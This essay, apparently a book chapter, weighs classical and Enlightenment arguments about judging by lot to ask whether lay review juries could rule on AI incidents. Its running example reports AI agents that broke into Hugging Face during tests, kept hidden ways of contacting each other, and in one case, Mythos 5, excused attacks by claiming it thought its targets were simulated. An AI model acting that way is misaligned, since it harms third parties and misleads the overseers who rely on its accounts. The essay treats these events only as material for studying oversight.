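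Silence alone would be weak evidence, but Xenophon attributes much the same view to Socrates in Book 3. There, Socrates says that real rulers are the people who know how to rule, as a captain knows how to run a ship, and not those who merely hold a sceptre, win an election, draw the right lot or seize power. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle also gives the lottery argument as an example of how Socrates argued, using athletes and a steersman. Aristotle was born fifteen years after Socrates died and must have relied on other people's accounts, but his different examples suggest that Xenophon's was not the only one he used.

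So Socrates probably did say something like this, but it is less clear what he wanted done about it. The classicist Gregory Vlastos read the Book 3 passage as an attack on magistrates and jurors chosen by lot. *Socrates δημοτικός* (roughly, "on the people's side") disagrees, partly because most leading Athenian politicians owed their power to persuasion rather than to any office, so someone who knew how to rule could do so without abolishing the lottery. Socrates also lists elections alongside lotteries as methods that don't make a person competent to rule. By that standard, being appointed by a minister doesn't make someone competent either, which should worry anyone who wants to replace a review jury with an appointed panel.

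### Cooks, archers and enemies of the people

A similar argument appears in the *Dissoi Logoi* ("Double Arguments"), an anonymous Greek work usually dated to the end of the fifth century BC. The writer asks why supporters of the lottery don't use it at home, where the slave who drives the team might then have to cook while the cook drives. The writer adds that nobody makes smiths and cobblers draw lots for each other's trades, or gives the cavalryman a bow and puts the archer on a horse. Equality by Lot, a blog about sortition, reproduces the chapter.

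In these examples, a lottery displaces people who are good at the work. A lottery for jurors does that only if it displaces specialists who would have judged better. In ordinary courts, those specialists are judges. They are harder to identify for an AI incident, because the work requires both reading logs and deciding blame, and engineers and judges are each trained in only one of these.

The author also argues that every city contains enemies of the people, who will destroy democracy if chosen by lot, so the people should elect officials who are well disposed towards them. This is a good argument against filling a single powerful post by lot. If one citizen in twenty is hostile, the lottery will pick a hostile official 5 percent of the time. A panel of twelve would have a hostile majority only about once in two million draws. But if the panel must be unanimous, one hostile juror can block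 a finding, and there is a 46 percent chance of drawing at least one.

Both texts are about officials, who had to collect money, supervise markets and maintain the temples, whereas jurors heard cases and voted. The first question is whether the argument works even for officials, and the second is how much this difference matters.

### How well the premises hold

Premise 1 is true only when some of the candidates can't do the job. If a ship carried ten equally good pilots, they could safely draw lots for the night watch. The rarer the necessary ability is among the candidates, the more foolish it is to choose by lot. The Athenians seem to have understood this, since they elected their generals rather than choosing them by lot.

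Premise 3 therefore matters most. The best discussion of it is in Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates describes how the Athenian Assembly, the mass meeting of citizens, took advice. It sent for builders when discussing a building and shipwrights when discussing ships. If anyone else tried to advise, however rich or handsome he was, the citizens laughed and shouted until he gave up or officers removed him. But when the Assembly discussed how to govern the city, a smith or a shoemaker could stand up and nobody asked who had taught him. Socrates infers that the Athenians think political skill can't be taught.

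Protagoras, a professional teacher who claimed to teach it, has another explanation. In the myth Plato has him tell, Zeus sends Hermes to bring human beings respect for others and a sense of right. Hermes asks whether to distribute them like medicine, where one doctor is enough for many people. Zeus tells him to give everyone a share, because cities cannot exist if only a few people have these qualities. Protagoras adds that nobody is simply born with them, and that people learn them over years from parents, nurses, schoolteachers and the laws.

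The observation behind Protagoras' story about Zeus is sound, though the story itself proves nothing. A city can manage with few doctors, but it could hardly manage if few of its people could tell fair treatment from unfair. This shows that nearly everyone has some sense of justice, but not that everyone has enough of it to govern, or that governing takes nothing else. Someone with a perfect sense of justice could still mismanage the grain supply. Protagoras' argument is more convincing for courts than for most public offices, because deciding what people owe one another is a larger part of a court's work.

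The Assembly also kept the decision for itself. Builders advised it on construction, and then the citizens voted, though most had little or no experience of building. A review jury that listened to engineers and then voted would follow the same procedure. Like the Assembly, it would need to recognize real expertise.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau reached a similar position. In *Elections*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he recommends choosing people deliberately for posts that need special talents, such as military commands, and drawing lots for judicial posts. For judicial posts, he writes, "good sense, justice, and integrity are enough", and in a well-constituted state all the citizens have these qualities. It is unclear how many states meet that condition, and Rousseau himself calls real democracy only an ideal.

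Good sense and integrity are usually enough to decide whether a man broke a promise, but not to recognise that a fall from six repeats in 20 replays to two could easily be chance. An honest, sensible person who has never studied statistics will probably get that wrong. The example is consistent with Rousseau's principle, but it shows that his conclusion about judicial posts doesn't hold for every question a modern court has to answer.

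The remaining claim is that mistakes in government are worse than mistakes in a craft. This is obviously true of starting a war. A review jury could also do serious damage, by clearing a dangerous system or ruining a careful company. But a pilot's mistake can sink the ship within minutes, while a later body could correct a jury's mistake if the rules allowed appeals, as Athenian rules did not. More importantly, high stakes are a reason to use whichever method makes the fewest grave mistakes. They don't show that relying on experts is that method, particularly if the available experts have something to gain from the result.

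### Plato's four complaints about jurors

Plato had a personal reason to distrust juries, since one had condemned his teacher. He makes at least four complaints about jurors or about laypeople in their position, and none depends on comparing a juror to a pilot.

Socrates' harshest complaint is that jurors are ignorant. In Plato's *Gorgias*, he predicts that if anyone took him to court he would be like "a doctor tried by a bench of children", with a cook as prosecutor. The cook tells the children that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and makes them swallow bitter drinks, whereas the cook has always given them treats. The doctor can truthfully answer only that he did it for their health, and the children howl. Sharples (1994) explains in *Plato on Democracy and Expertise* that the prosecutor is a cook because Plato classes both cookery and rhetoric as kinds of flattery, whose practitioners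 cannot explain what they are doing.

AI testing offers an uncomfortably close parallel to Plato's example of a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of children. UK AISI ran its tests with the usual safeguards off and the internet connected, and a lawyer could present those facts the way the cook presents the doctor's treatments. The testers would answer that they have to remove the safeguards to find out what a model does without them. That is true, but it sounds rather like the doctor's defense that he acted for the children's health. Adult jurors should still be able to see that this answer explains the missing safeguards better than it explains the open connection.

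Unlike the children in Plato's story, most adults have been through some unpleasant treatment and know why they agreed to it. Plato also gives his doctor a very poor defence, with no recovered patients or second doctor to call as witnesses. The story is a fair warning about trials in which uninformed people hear two speeches and vote. Athenian trials were roughly like that, but nobody proposes the same for a review jury.

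In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates complains that lawyers persuade jurors without teaching them. He uses a robbery trial to argue that true belief is not the same as knowledge. No speaker, he says, could teach jurors who weren't there the truth about the robbery in the short time the water-clock allows, so a speaker can only persuade them. If they reach the right verdict, they hold a true belief but still don't know what happened.

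Socrates' two reasons seem to conflict, as the philosopher Myles Burnyeat pointed out. If jurors lack only time, a longer trial would give them knowledge, but if only an eyewitness can know, no trial would be long enough. Nawar (2013), in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, answers that the two reasons apply to different facts, because people can know some things only by seeing them and can learn others without seeing them. On his reading, people see and learn through their own ability, whereas someone merely persuaded by a speech owes the belief to the speaker's ability.

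This complaint applies to every court, as Socrates acknowledges when he mentions "the best of judges", and to expert investigators too. METR's researchers did not see the agents attack Hugging Face and had to piece the attack together from records, as a jury would. Plato also accepts that the verdict may be correct, which is what the parties mostly care about. If Nawar is right about passivity, jurors would do better to question witnesses and ask to see particular passages of a transcript than to listen to speeches. Jurors in an AI case may even have an advantage over jurors in a robbery case, because investigators can often rerun the model while the jury watches.

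The third complaint is haste. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates addresses the jurors about his penalty just after they convict him. He tells them that they would have believed him if Athens required capital trials to last several days, as other places did, and that they had too little time to get rid of strong prejudices.

Socrates' claim that one more day would have saved him can't be checked, and it is hard to reconcile with the *Gorgias*. Extra days wouldn't have helped the doctor, because the children would have gone on wanting sweets. Socrates' complaint about the short trial makes sense only if ordinary jurors can learn. The vote slightly supports the idea that they can. If the usual figures of 280 to 220 are right, thirty jurors changing their minds would have produced a tie and acquitted him. But Socrates also tells the men who condemned him that they had wanted to hear him wail and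 beg, and in wanting that they do resemble the children.

Lack of time is the easiest of these faults to fix, though only in part. Most of the roughly 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts are longer than a million tokens. That is about 750,000 words, which would take a juror about fifty hours to read. However long they served, jurors would have to let somebody else choose what they read, so they would have to decide whom to trust.

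According to the fourth complaint, they can't. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person could have a general knowledge of who knows what, without knowing the subjects themselves. He argues as follows:

1. What makes someone a doctor is knowledge of health and disease.
2. To test a supposed doctor, one must therefore check whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether his treatments are right.
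3. Only someone who knows medicine can check these things.
4. Therefore, nobody without medical knowledge can tell a doctor from a quack.

This objection is more damaging than the other complaints because it also applies to the usual remedy for them. Bringing in engineers to inform ignorant jurors does little good if the jurors can't tell a competent engineer from one who only sounds competent. The second step of the argument is weak, though, because a layperson who can't follow the medicine can still find out whether the doctor's patients recover, what other doctors think and who is paying for the advice. Modern philosophers have worked out such indirect tests in some detail. Socrates doesn't seem wholly confident in the argument either, since a page or so later he suspects that the whole inquiry has been worthless.

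Indirect tests work less well in a young field. A pilot may have a record of twenty years of safe arrivals, but nobody has a record that long of correctly diagnosing misbehaving AI agents. Replays can make up for some of this. A juror can see how UK AISI's replays weakened the excuse that Mythos 5 had thought its targets were simulated without knowing anything about neural networks. But the juror still has to trust whoever ran the replays and know that there were enough of them.

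### Judging the rudder

Aristotle takes up the same difficulty in the *Politics*. If only a physician can judge whether a treatment was right, then physicians should answer to other physicians, and by the same reasoning the people should not call magistrates to account. He gives several answers to this argument.

One of Aristotle's arguments is that the maker of a thing is not always its best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, the guest judges a feast better than the cook, and the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter. Xenophon's accuser used the pilot as an example of an expert whom nobody would replace with an amateur, but in Aristotle's example the pilot is the user judging the carpenter's work.

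Users can tell whether a thing works, but often not why it failed. A guest who is sick after dinner knows that something was wrong with the meal, but needs someone else to find out whether it was the fish or the water. Hugging Face was a third party harmed by OpenAI's agents, not a user of them. Third parties are good judges of how badly they were harmed and how much risk they should have to accept from others. Aristotle's argument strongly supports letting laypeople judge those matters, but it gives little support for letting them judge causes.

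Aristotle also observes that the word "physician" covers educated people who have studied medicine without practising it, and that their judgement counts as much as a professional's. A juror who had spent three days learning about logs and replays would have only a little of this kind of education, but would still be better prepared to judge than the jury of children.

Aristotle's most famous answer is that a crowd may judge better than a few good men because each member notices something different, just as a feast to which many people contribute beats a dinner that one person pays for. He adds that the power to decide belongs to the court, not to the individual juror. He did not think every crowd could judge better in this way, and remarked that some people are hardly better than animals. Hatzistavrou (2021), in *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*, argues that Aristotle had in mind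 something like a body of citizen-soldiers, who judge particular policies well because of their extensive combined experience, although they understand politics less well than the best citizens do.

If that is right, the argument works only where the crowd has relevant experience. Twelve people drawn at random will have plenty of experience of employers, deadlines, excuses and failed repairs, but probably none of reading an agent's transcript. Hatzistavrou also notes that when Aristotle discusses the power of the ordinary, mostly poor majority, he compares their judgement to coarse food, which is wholesome when mixed with purer food. On that view, a jury should have expert help when it judges technical matters.

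Aristotle gives the example of the lawgiver Solon, who let the people elect magistrates and call them to account but did not let them hold office alone. This separates practising a skill from judging its results, and it is the best reply to the pilot argument because people who could not be trusted to steer a ship can still judge how well the pilot steered it.

Plato had already ridiculed the idea in his *Statesman*. A speaker imagines a city so tired of bad doctors and ship's captains that it calls an assembly at which anyone may give an opinion on medicine or navigation. The majority's views become written rules. Officials chosen by lot then treat the sick and command the ships according to these rules, and at the end of the year courts chosen by lot try them for breaking the rules. Anyone who inquires into medicine or navigation beyond the rules can be prosecuted for corrupting the young,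 as Socrates was. The speaker and his companion agree that every art would soon be ruined.

Judging is less separate from practising than Solon's arrangement makes it seem, because the power to punish practitioners also influences how they practise. A captain who expects a lay court to fine him for leaving the prescribed route will stay on it even in a storm. Similarly, if review juries treated a published safety checklist as definitive, a developer with a better method might keep to the worse one because it was on the list.

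In Plato's imaginary city, the ignorant both write and enforce the rules, but jurors could apply rules written by competent people. The speaker also concedes that an official who ignored the rules for money or as a favour, without expert knowledge, would do more harm than the rules did. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company dropped a precaution because it knew better or because it was in a hurry, so a sensible jury would start from the written standard and let the developer explain any departure from it.

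Even Plato left some room for lay judges. His late work, the *Laws*, still treats the lottery as a concession to popular discontent, which a city should use as seldom as possible. But under its laws, a rural official accused of a minor wrong against local people had to answer to "the villagers and neighbors", who knew how he had treated them even if they knew little about his duties.

### The restart of 7 July

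Suppose a review jury has to decide whether OpenAI was careless when it restarted its tests on 7 July 2026, the day after switching to a fresh copy of the system the agents had broken into. The jurors only have to judge the people responsible for securing that system and training the model, not do that work themselves. The pilot argument therefore does not apply to them, but Plato's complaints are harder to answer.

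How much the jurors' ignorance matters depends on the question. They would have to decide whether it was reasonable to carry on after repairing one fault when there might be others. People make that kind of decision about cars and boilers, and Protagoras and Rousseau were right to think that it takes no rare talent. But the jurors would also have to decide whether a competent engineer could have found the agents' remaining ways of contacting each other, and judging that takes much of the knowledge an engineer would need to find them. Any passenger can see that the ship has run aground, but it takes some knowledge of currents to judge whether the pilot could have avoided the rocks.

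The complaint about persuasion still holds too, but it is no reason to prefer an alternative to the jury. Three professors of computer security would also have to learn from witnesses and documents what OpenAI's staff had understood on 7 July. Haste is a danger only if the organisers allow too few days.

Recognising expertise remains almost as hard. Suppose one security engineer testifies that any competent team would have searched for other routes before restarting, and another testifies that switching to a fresh copy was normal practice. Both are well qualified and sound sure. No replay can settle what counted as competent practice in July 2026, and telling the jurors that they are only judging doesn't help, because their judgment requires choosing between the two engineers. They could ask what other companies had done after similar faults, if those companies were willing to say, and whether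 either engineer had worked for OpenAI or one of its competitors. If the answers didn't help them choose, the jurors might, like the children who believed the cook, believe whichever engineer was the better speaker.

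## Burke's objection, Montesquieu's caveat and the screening of jurors

If jurors might believe whichever engineer speaks better, one remedy is to choose the jurors more carefully. Two eighteenth-century writers disagreed about how far such care can correct the faults of a lottery. Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the British Parliament, thought it wrong in principle to choose people by lot for the government of a large country. Four decades earlier, the French jurist Montesquieu had also called the lot defective in *Spirit of Laws* (1748), but he thought good lawgivers could correct it.

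### The lot has no tendency to fit the person to the duty

Burke attacked the lottery in a few sentences of *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He had just said that office should be open to talent from any class or trade, "but not indifferently to every man". He then rejected rotation, appointment by lot, and any kind of election that works like them. His argument runs as follows:

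1. The only qualification for government is virtue and wisdom, "actual or presumptive".
2. A good method of appointment therefore picks people with a view to the duty, or else fits the duty and the person to each other.
3. A lottery has no tendency, direct or indirect, to do either.
4. Therefore a lottery cannot be generally good "in a government conversant in extensive objects", meaning one with large and varied business.

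Burke left premise 2 unstated. His argument, unlike the pilot argument, does not depend on comparing governing to a craft. It requires only that some people govern better than others, so someone who denies that governing is a skill would still have to answer it. Pointing to excellent people whom a lottery happened to choose does not answer it, since Burke's complaint is that nothing made their selection likely.

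The conclusion is narrower than it first seems. Burke was writing about the French National Assembly, which was redesigning a whole country. He thought an unfit person did most harm in a position of "unbounded power, for undefined and undefinable purposes", and he contrasted the Assembly with the House of Commons, where law, custom, the Lords and the Crown limited what members could do. A review jury would be far more restrained than either body, because it would answer set questions about one event and could not write a law. Its finding might still change how every developer tests its agents, so its work could have wider effects than it first appears.

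Premise 3 is true of a bare lottery, but it fails if the people in the draw have first passed a relevant examination. Burke wanted rare merit to go through "some sort of probation", which is a fair description of screening. If the organisers can't find people who suit the duty, his wording also allows them to adapt it to the people they have, by teaching them what they need to know or asking them narrower questions.

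Elsewhere in the *Reflections*, Burke complains about a rule that barred members of the French assembly from serving again for two years. He says they had to stop just as they were beginning to learn the trade, like chimney-sweepers. A review jury has this fault in an extreme form, because its members would spend a week or more learning to read transcripts and replays and then go home. Burke thought the French were so afraid of representatives betraying their trust that they forgot to ask whether those representatives were fit for the work. The designers of a review jury face a similar trade-off, because short service and a ban on insiders make a panel harder to capture but less competent.

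Burke was not recommending specialists, however, since he complained just as loudly that the Assembly had too many lawyers. He thought people who spend their lives within one profession are "rather disabled than qualified" for anything that depends on wide knowledge of other people, and that lawyers were useful in an assembly but harmful once they dominated it. Similarly, twelve security engineers would be good judges of whether OpenAI could have found the agents' other routes, but no better than anyone else at deciding how much risk a company may impose on strangers. Some of Burke's reasons are bad. He thought the state would suffer oppression if hairdressers and candle-makers ruled it, and he offered little evidence beyond their occupations, but premise 3 doesn't depend on his contempt for them.

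Burke's view also weakens the argument from equal standing. He held that everyone has a right to justice but that nobody has a natural right to a share of power, which is "a thing to be settled by convention". Francis Canavan writes in his foreword to *Select Works of Edmund Burke, Volume 2* (1999) that Burke cared that government served people's real interests, not that it registered every person's will. Someone who agrees with Burke will support a review jury only if its findings are good.

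### Burke's defence of juries

Burke had nevertheless defended juries, knowing that jurors were chosen at random. In a speech of 7 March 1771, which appears in *Burke's Writings and Speeches, Volume the Seventh*, he supported a bill on libel trials. Judges at the time told jurors to decide only whether the defendant had published the words and whom the words referred to, and left the judge to decide whether the words were criminal. Burke objected that the whole crime lay in the intention and tendency of the writing. He pointed out that nobody told jurors in a burglary trial to find only that the goods were taken and leave guilt to the judge. The bill failed, but in 1792 Parliament gave libel juries the power to decide guilt.

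Burke thought that jurors, "taken at random out of a mass of men infinitely large", would be as varied as the population, and that a timid jury would give way to an intimidating judge. A brave jury couldn't inspire the next one, because juries gave no reasons. He therefore wanted a statute to define juries' powers, and he insisted that they take the law from the judge. He also argued that the Commons was well placed to supervise the judges because its members were outside the legal profession and had no professional loyalties to protect. Supporters of a review jury likewise argue that outsiders are well placed to supervise AI companies.

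Burke's objection would apply to a review jury that could decide only what the logs recorded. Such a jury would have little to decide, because nobody disputes that the agents broke into Hugging Face. It could not consider the disputed questions, which are what the agents thought they were doing and whether OpenAI was careless.

*The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke, Vol. XI* contains his fullest account of how to prove intent, in a report he wrote in 1794 for a Commons committee on the trial of Warren Hastings. The Commons had impeached Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, for corruption and abuse of power, and the House of Lords had by then sat for 118 days over six years. Burke was leading the prosecution and resented the rulings that had kept his evidence out, so he wrote the report as an advocate. The Lords acquitted Hastings the following year.

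Burke wrote that an intention can be proved only by confession, which is simple but rare, or by circumstances, such as a person's threats and promises, false excuses, or silence when an answer was called for. No list of these circumstances could be complete, and connecting them to an intention depends more on "the sagacity of the observer than on the excellence of any rule". The circumstances also gain force as they accumulate, so he objected when the Lords made the prosecution justify each item separately before hearing it.

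Burke described the presumptions used in criminal cases as common observations that people have turned into maxims, such as that someone who receives a letter has probably read it. If he is right, no profession can certify the ability that jurors need. Jurors have spent their lives making such observations about other people, and they can apply them to a manager at OpenAI who ignored a warning. They have no comparable experience of AI agents. A model that gives a false excuse may not be doing so for the reasons a guilty person would, and its reasoning text may leave out what caused its conduct, even when the text looks like a confession. Burke's account therefore supports letting lay jurors judge the state of mind of a developer's staff much more than it supports letting them judge what a model intended.

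Burke noticed a similar limit. He argued that the ordinary English courts were the wrong place to try Hastings because their rules fitted India badly, having grown out of disputes among people "in a narrow vicinage" who shared a language, a religion and habits.

Jurors' shrewdness about people can also mislead them when the question is technical. Burke's model of a well-run trial was that of Captain John Donellan, whom a jury convicted in 1781 of poisoning his brother-in-law. The evidence was circumstantial. For instance, Donellan had rinsed out the medicine bottles after the death, which looked very suspicious. But the surgeon John Hunter testified that the dissection proved only that the body had decayed, and writers have argued ever since about whether there was a poisoning. Jurors are good at seeing why a man might rinse out a bottle, but they could not work out from that what had killed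 Donellan's brother-in-law.

Burke noted that a common-law trial had to finish while "the bodily force and the memory" of those present held out, which then meant about a day. Courts without juries could adjourn and hear new witnesses. Modern jurors go home at night, so they can hear far longer cases. Relying on documents can make a case very long. In the Hastings trial, the prosecution's evidence alone took 51 days, partly because clerks often had to read out a long paper to prove one short fact.

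### Montesquieu's corrections

Montesquieu thought the lot natural to democracy. It "offends no one" and gives every citizen some hope of serving. But because it is "in itself defective", he wrote, the best lawgivers had tried to amend it. He credited Solon with keeping military commands and expensive offices out of the lottery, and with four rules for the posts that remained in it:

- Only people who put themselves forward could be drawn.
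- Judges examined whoever was drawn.
- Anyone could accuse that person of being unworthy.
- At the end of the term, the official faced another judgment on how he had behaved.

Historians now credit later reformers with much of this system. Montesquieu thought it worked mainly by deterrence, since an unqualified man would hesitate to volunteer if he had to face an examination, a possible accusation and a final trial. If he was right, the lottery did tend, indirectly, to select suitable people, and Burke's premise 3 was false of Athens.

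Montesquieu's more important claim for a review jury is that the people are "capable of calling others to an account for their administration" although they could not conduct it themselves. Aristotle had reported a similar division of roles under Solon. Montesquieu's reason is that people judge well when they can rely on "facts that are obvious to sense", such as that a general has won many battles, or that a judge works hard and nobody has charged him with bribery. He thinks they cannot manage "an intricate affair" or recognise the critical moment to act.

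This reason also limits the claim, because laypeople can call officials to account only for failures they can see. Investigators can make some failures visible. Once METR had set out the dates on which OpenAI found a fault, paused and restarted, anyone could follow the sequence. But whether the repair of 6 July was technically adequate is still an intricate affair.

Burke said something very similar in 1780, when he opposed a bill for more frequent elections. Voters could see "whether we are tools of a court, or their honest servants", he told the Commons, but they had neither the study nor the experience to judge particular measures. Both writers were wary of popular rule, yet neither had much evidence for this view of voters' abilities. Montesquieu cited the remarkable series of good leaders the Athenians and Romans had elected, but that is weak evidence of how well they would have judged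 a disputed accident. He also wanted the people to vote in public, so that "the lower class" would follow their superiors. He was confident in ordinary voters partly because he assumed they would be told what to think, and jurors who deliberate in secret would not have that guidance.

Some modern writers on sortition set nearly the same limit. Equality by Lot suggests leaving specialised or routine work to a professional body that a randomly chosen body appoints and monitors, partly because dull work would attract few motivated volunteers. In *What Sortition Can and Cannot Do*, Sutherland argues that randomly chosen bodies can serve only an "aggregative judgment role", which roughly means weighing what others put before them and voting, and a review jury would do only that.

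In his chapter on the English constitution, part of which *The “Celebrated Montesquieu”* reprints, Montesquieu argued that no permanent body should hold the power to judge. He wanted people drawn from the public to form a tribunal "that should last only so long as necessity requires", so that citizens would fear the office and not the men who held it. His concern is the opposite of Burke's complaint about the chimney-sweepers, and both have a point. A standing panel would get better at reading transcripts, but AI companies would also get to know its members. Replacing the jurors each time while keeping the same trained staff and teaching materials would preserve some of the experience.

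The chapter also says that a person accused of a serious crime should help choose the judges, or at least be able to reject so many that the rest seem to be the accused's own choice. Carrithers, in *Democracy*, notes that Montesquieu praised Rome for seating jurors only with both parties' consent and for having them decide only guilt or innocence, while the law fixed the punishment. Montesquieu also wanted judges to be the accused's equals, and nobles to try nobles, because the public envies the great. His aim was to protect the accused from hostile judges. An AI company might cite him to argue that engineers and executives should judge it, but removing hostile jurors would protect it without filling the panel with people who may one day want the same leniency.

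### What the dokimasia tested

The examination that Montesquieu described, the dokimasia, did not test competence, so it is not an Athenian precedent for testing jurors.

Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution* lists the questions that the nine archons, the senior magistrates, had to answer. The questions covered the candidate's parents and their districts, the location of his family's shrines and tombs, whether he treated his parents well and paid his taxes, and whether he had served on military campaigns. The presiding officer then asked if anyone wished to accuse him. The Athenians were checking that he was a citizen in good standing, and nobody asked whether he knew how to do the job.

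The dokimasia also applied to officials, including the Council of 500, and not to jurors. Jurors only had to be eligible and swear the oath, though an ineligible man who served could be prosecuted. They did not have to give a final account either. In Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps* (422 BC), an elderly juror boasts that he and his colleagues answer to nobody. Of Montesquieu's four corrections, only volunteering plainly applied to Athenian jurors.

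Testing jurors' skill therefore goes beyond the Athenian model. That may be justified, since Athenian jurors never had to interpret a replay. But the dokimasia also shows how an examination can stray from its purpose. In a surviving speech by Lysias, Mantitheus, who had been chosen by lot for the Council, defends himself against the charge that he had served in the cavalry under the Thirty, the oligarchy that had briefly ruled Athens. The charge concerned his politics rather than his ability to do a councillor's work.

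Montesquieu's corrections would need changing for a review jury:

- Volunteering would do harm, because it favours people with a stake in AI.
- An examination for conflicts of interest is clearly worthwhile.
- Open accusation would require publishing the jurors' names, which would help anyone who wanted to bribe or threaten them. It would be safer to let people report a conflict in confidence to whoever presides.
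- A final trial would frighten jurors who had to rule against a rich company. Written reasons would make the jury answerable for its finding, and the organisers could reserve punishment for jurors who took bribes or lied about their connections.

### Voir dire

Voir dire, the questioning of summoned jurors, is the closest modern equivalent of the dokimasia. Organisers can use it to remove people who work for a party, own its shares or have already made up their minds. Such bias is a serious risk in an AI case, and no other device deals with it as directly. The grounds for exclusion must be fairly narrow, though, because excluding everyone who used the developer's products or held its shares through a pension fund could remove a large and unrepresentative part of the population.

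Removals made without a stated reason cause more trouble. In a federal civil case, each side may normally strike three jurors this way. The Supreme Court has forbidden strikes based on race or sex, but lawyers may still strike people for their occupation or education. Some trial lawyers are wary of jurors with technical training, because the other jurors may treat such a person as an expert witness whom nobody can cross-examine. The side with the weaker technical case has more to gain from removing jurors with that training.

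Three strikes are usually enough for one side to remove everyone with relevant training. Suppose that one adult in ten has training that would help in reading a log, and that the court needs 18 people so that twelve remain after each side has used its three strikes. About 90 percent of the time, the 18 will include no more than three trained people. Twelve people drawn without strikes would include at least one trained person 72 percent of the time. Burke objected that the lot has no tendency to select the right person for the duty, and voir dire can make that person even less likely to serve.

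Lawyers do not always use their strikes this way. In the 2012 patent trial between Apple and Samsung, Velvin Hogan, a retired engineer who held a patent, stayed on the jury and became its foreman. After the jury awarded Apple more than a billion dollars, he told interviewers how he had helped the other jurors understand patents. Samsung asked for a new trial, partly because he had not mentioned an old lawsuit during voir dire, and the judge refused. A trained juror may help the others avoid mistakes, but neither side is present during deliberations to correct any he makes himself.

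A review jury should keep the removal of jurors for a stated reason and drop strikes that need no reason. England abolished such strikes in 1988, and Arizona did in 2022. Without them, the parties would lose some of the sense of having chosen their judges, which Montesquieu valued, and a juror who hid a bias well would be harder to remove. Those drawbacks seem smaller than the harm of letting a company's lawyers remove every programmer.

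### Special juries of merchants

In the eighteenth century, Lord Mansfield, the English chief justice, often tried commercial cases with special juries of London merchants. The merchants already knew what traders meant by the terms of an insurance policy or a bill of exchange, and he relied on their knowledge of commercial custom as he developed the law. Similarly, a special jury of security engineers would probably know whether restarting a system after switching to a fresh copy was normal practice in July 2026. Ordinary jurors could learn this only from witnesses.

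But both sides in a merchants' dispute were usually merchants, so the jury had no obvious reason to prefer either. In the Hugging Face case, both companies belong to the same industry, but the next victim might be a hospital or a private person. Engineers on the jury would then set the standard of care their own profession owes to outsiders. If the whole industry was careless, they might well accept carelessness as normal.

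Special juries were also easy to manipulate. A court officer picked 48 names, each side struck out 12, and the jury came from the remaining 24. The Crown used the same procedure to prosecute writers for libel. Reformers accused officials of filling the lists with dependable men who served repeatedly and wanted to keep earning a guinea a case. Whoever decides who qualifies as a juror has a good deal of control over the verdict. England abolished most special juries in 1949 and the last of them, for commercial cases in the City of London, in 1971. The idea survives in Germany, where two business people sit beside a professional judge in commercial chambers.

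### Education requirements

A rule that every juror must have a university degree would at least be hard to manipulate in a particular case, because it would be fixed in advance and easy to check. Vaguer standards are much more dangerous. Southern US states long used requirements of "intelligence" and good character to keep Black citizens off juries. Federal law now requires only that jurors know enough English to fill in the questionnaire and follow the trial.

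Choosing jurors only from graduates would make juries much less representative. Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of adults and its members are half as likely as other people to have a degree. They make up only 11 percent of graduates, so the chance that a jury of twelve includes none of them rises from 7 to 24 percent.

The gain is doubtful, because a degree is a poor measure of the ability in question. A history graduate may never have studied probability, while an electrician who left school at sixteen may have spent years tracing faults through complicated systems. Education probably has some general benefit, but a few days of good teaching would do more for the specific skills jurors need, and would exclude nobody.

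### Expert assessors

An assessor is a specialist who sits with a court and advises it. English Admiralty judges have long used assessors in collision cases, usually Elder Brethren of Trinity House, who are experienced mariners. They advise on seamanship and the judge decides, so the court gets expert advice without needing an expert to decide the case.

Burke's report on the Hastings trial is the best warning of how this can go wrong. Professional judges attended the Lords to advise on the law. The Lords consulted them in private twelve times about whether evidence was admissible, and the judges gave no reasons for their answers. Once, the prosecutors wanted to show that a man named Kelleram had fallen behind on the rent for land that Hastings had let to him. The Lords asked whether the prosecutors could offer this evidence, and whether it would be admissible if the arrears had begun immediately.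 The judges said no to the first question and ignored the second, and the Lords rejected all the evidence. Burke concluded that the advisers had "in effect tried the cause".

Burke had lost the argument over that evidence, so he was hardly neutral, but his complaints suggest sensible rules for assessors. They should answer in open session, give reasons, and deal only with general questions, as he said judges had done in earlier trials. A juror could ask an assessor how often chance alone would reduce the repeats in 20 replays from six to two, but not whether OpenAI had been careless. English courts have moved in the same direction. In 2004 the Court of Appeal held, in a case about a collision involving the ship *Bow Spring*, that the parties must have a chance to comment on the assessors' advice.

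Choosing assessors is harder. Burke feared that the Lords, if they could do nothing without the judges, would one day have to rely on "the authority of those whom they are appointed to judge". A review jury would face this problem from the start, because so many qualified advisers have ties to the industry. It would be better to draw two assessors by lot from a published list of qualified people, after removing those with ties to the parties, than to let each side appoint a favourite. Letting each side appoint one would merely add two more partisan experts.

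Assessors who don't vote leave the jury formally as representative as before, but jurors who feel unable to judge the evidence may adopt whatever the assessor seems to think. Keeping assessors out of the jury room would help, and so would having two of them, since jurors who hear two specialists disagree will realise that they have to think for themselves. Non-voting assessors are probably the most useful of the devices for a technical case, because they add knowledge without excluding anybody.

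### A comprehension test after training

The remaining possibility is to teach the jurors for a few days and then test them. A test is a more direct measure than a degree of whether jurors know what they need to, and the teaching gives people with little schooling a chance to learn the material first. Ordinary trial courts do not test jurors this way.

A short test will often pass or fail the wrong jurors. Suppose it has ten questions, each with four answers to choose from, and a pass mark of eight. A juror who has understood 80 percent of the material and guesses the rest will fail about 18 percent of the time, while one who has understood only half and guesses the rest will pass about 21 percent of the time. A longer test would make fewer mistakes, but it would also favour people who are used to exams, and so bring back part of the bias of an education requirement.

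Whoever writes the questions could also influence the verdict. A fair question would be whether six repeats in 20 replays show that a model misbehaves in 30 percent of its ordinary work, because every competent expert would say that they don't. But the parties may dispute whether reasoning text reveals why a model acted, so a question about that would be unfair. A company that got its own answer into the marking scheme could have jurors who disagreed with it removed before the hearing. Both sides should therefore have to approve every question.

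Jurors could also cheat if failing the test meant going home. Those who wanted to avoid two weeks of service could fail on purpose, while those determined to punish or protect the company would study hard, so service would in effect become voluntary. Jurors who fail should instead stay, repeat the lesson and try again. If most of them get the same question wrong, the teaching was probably bad, and the organisers should correct it before anyone gives evidence.

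## When a group of lay people judges better than one expert

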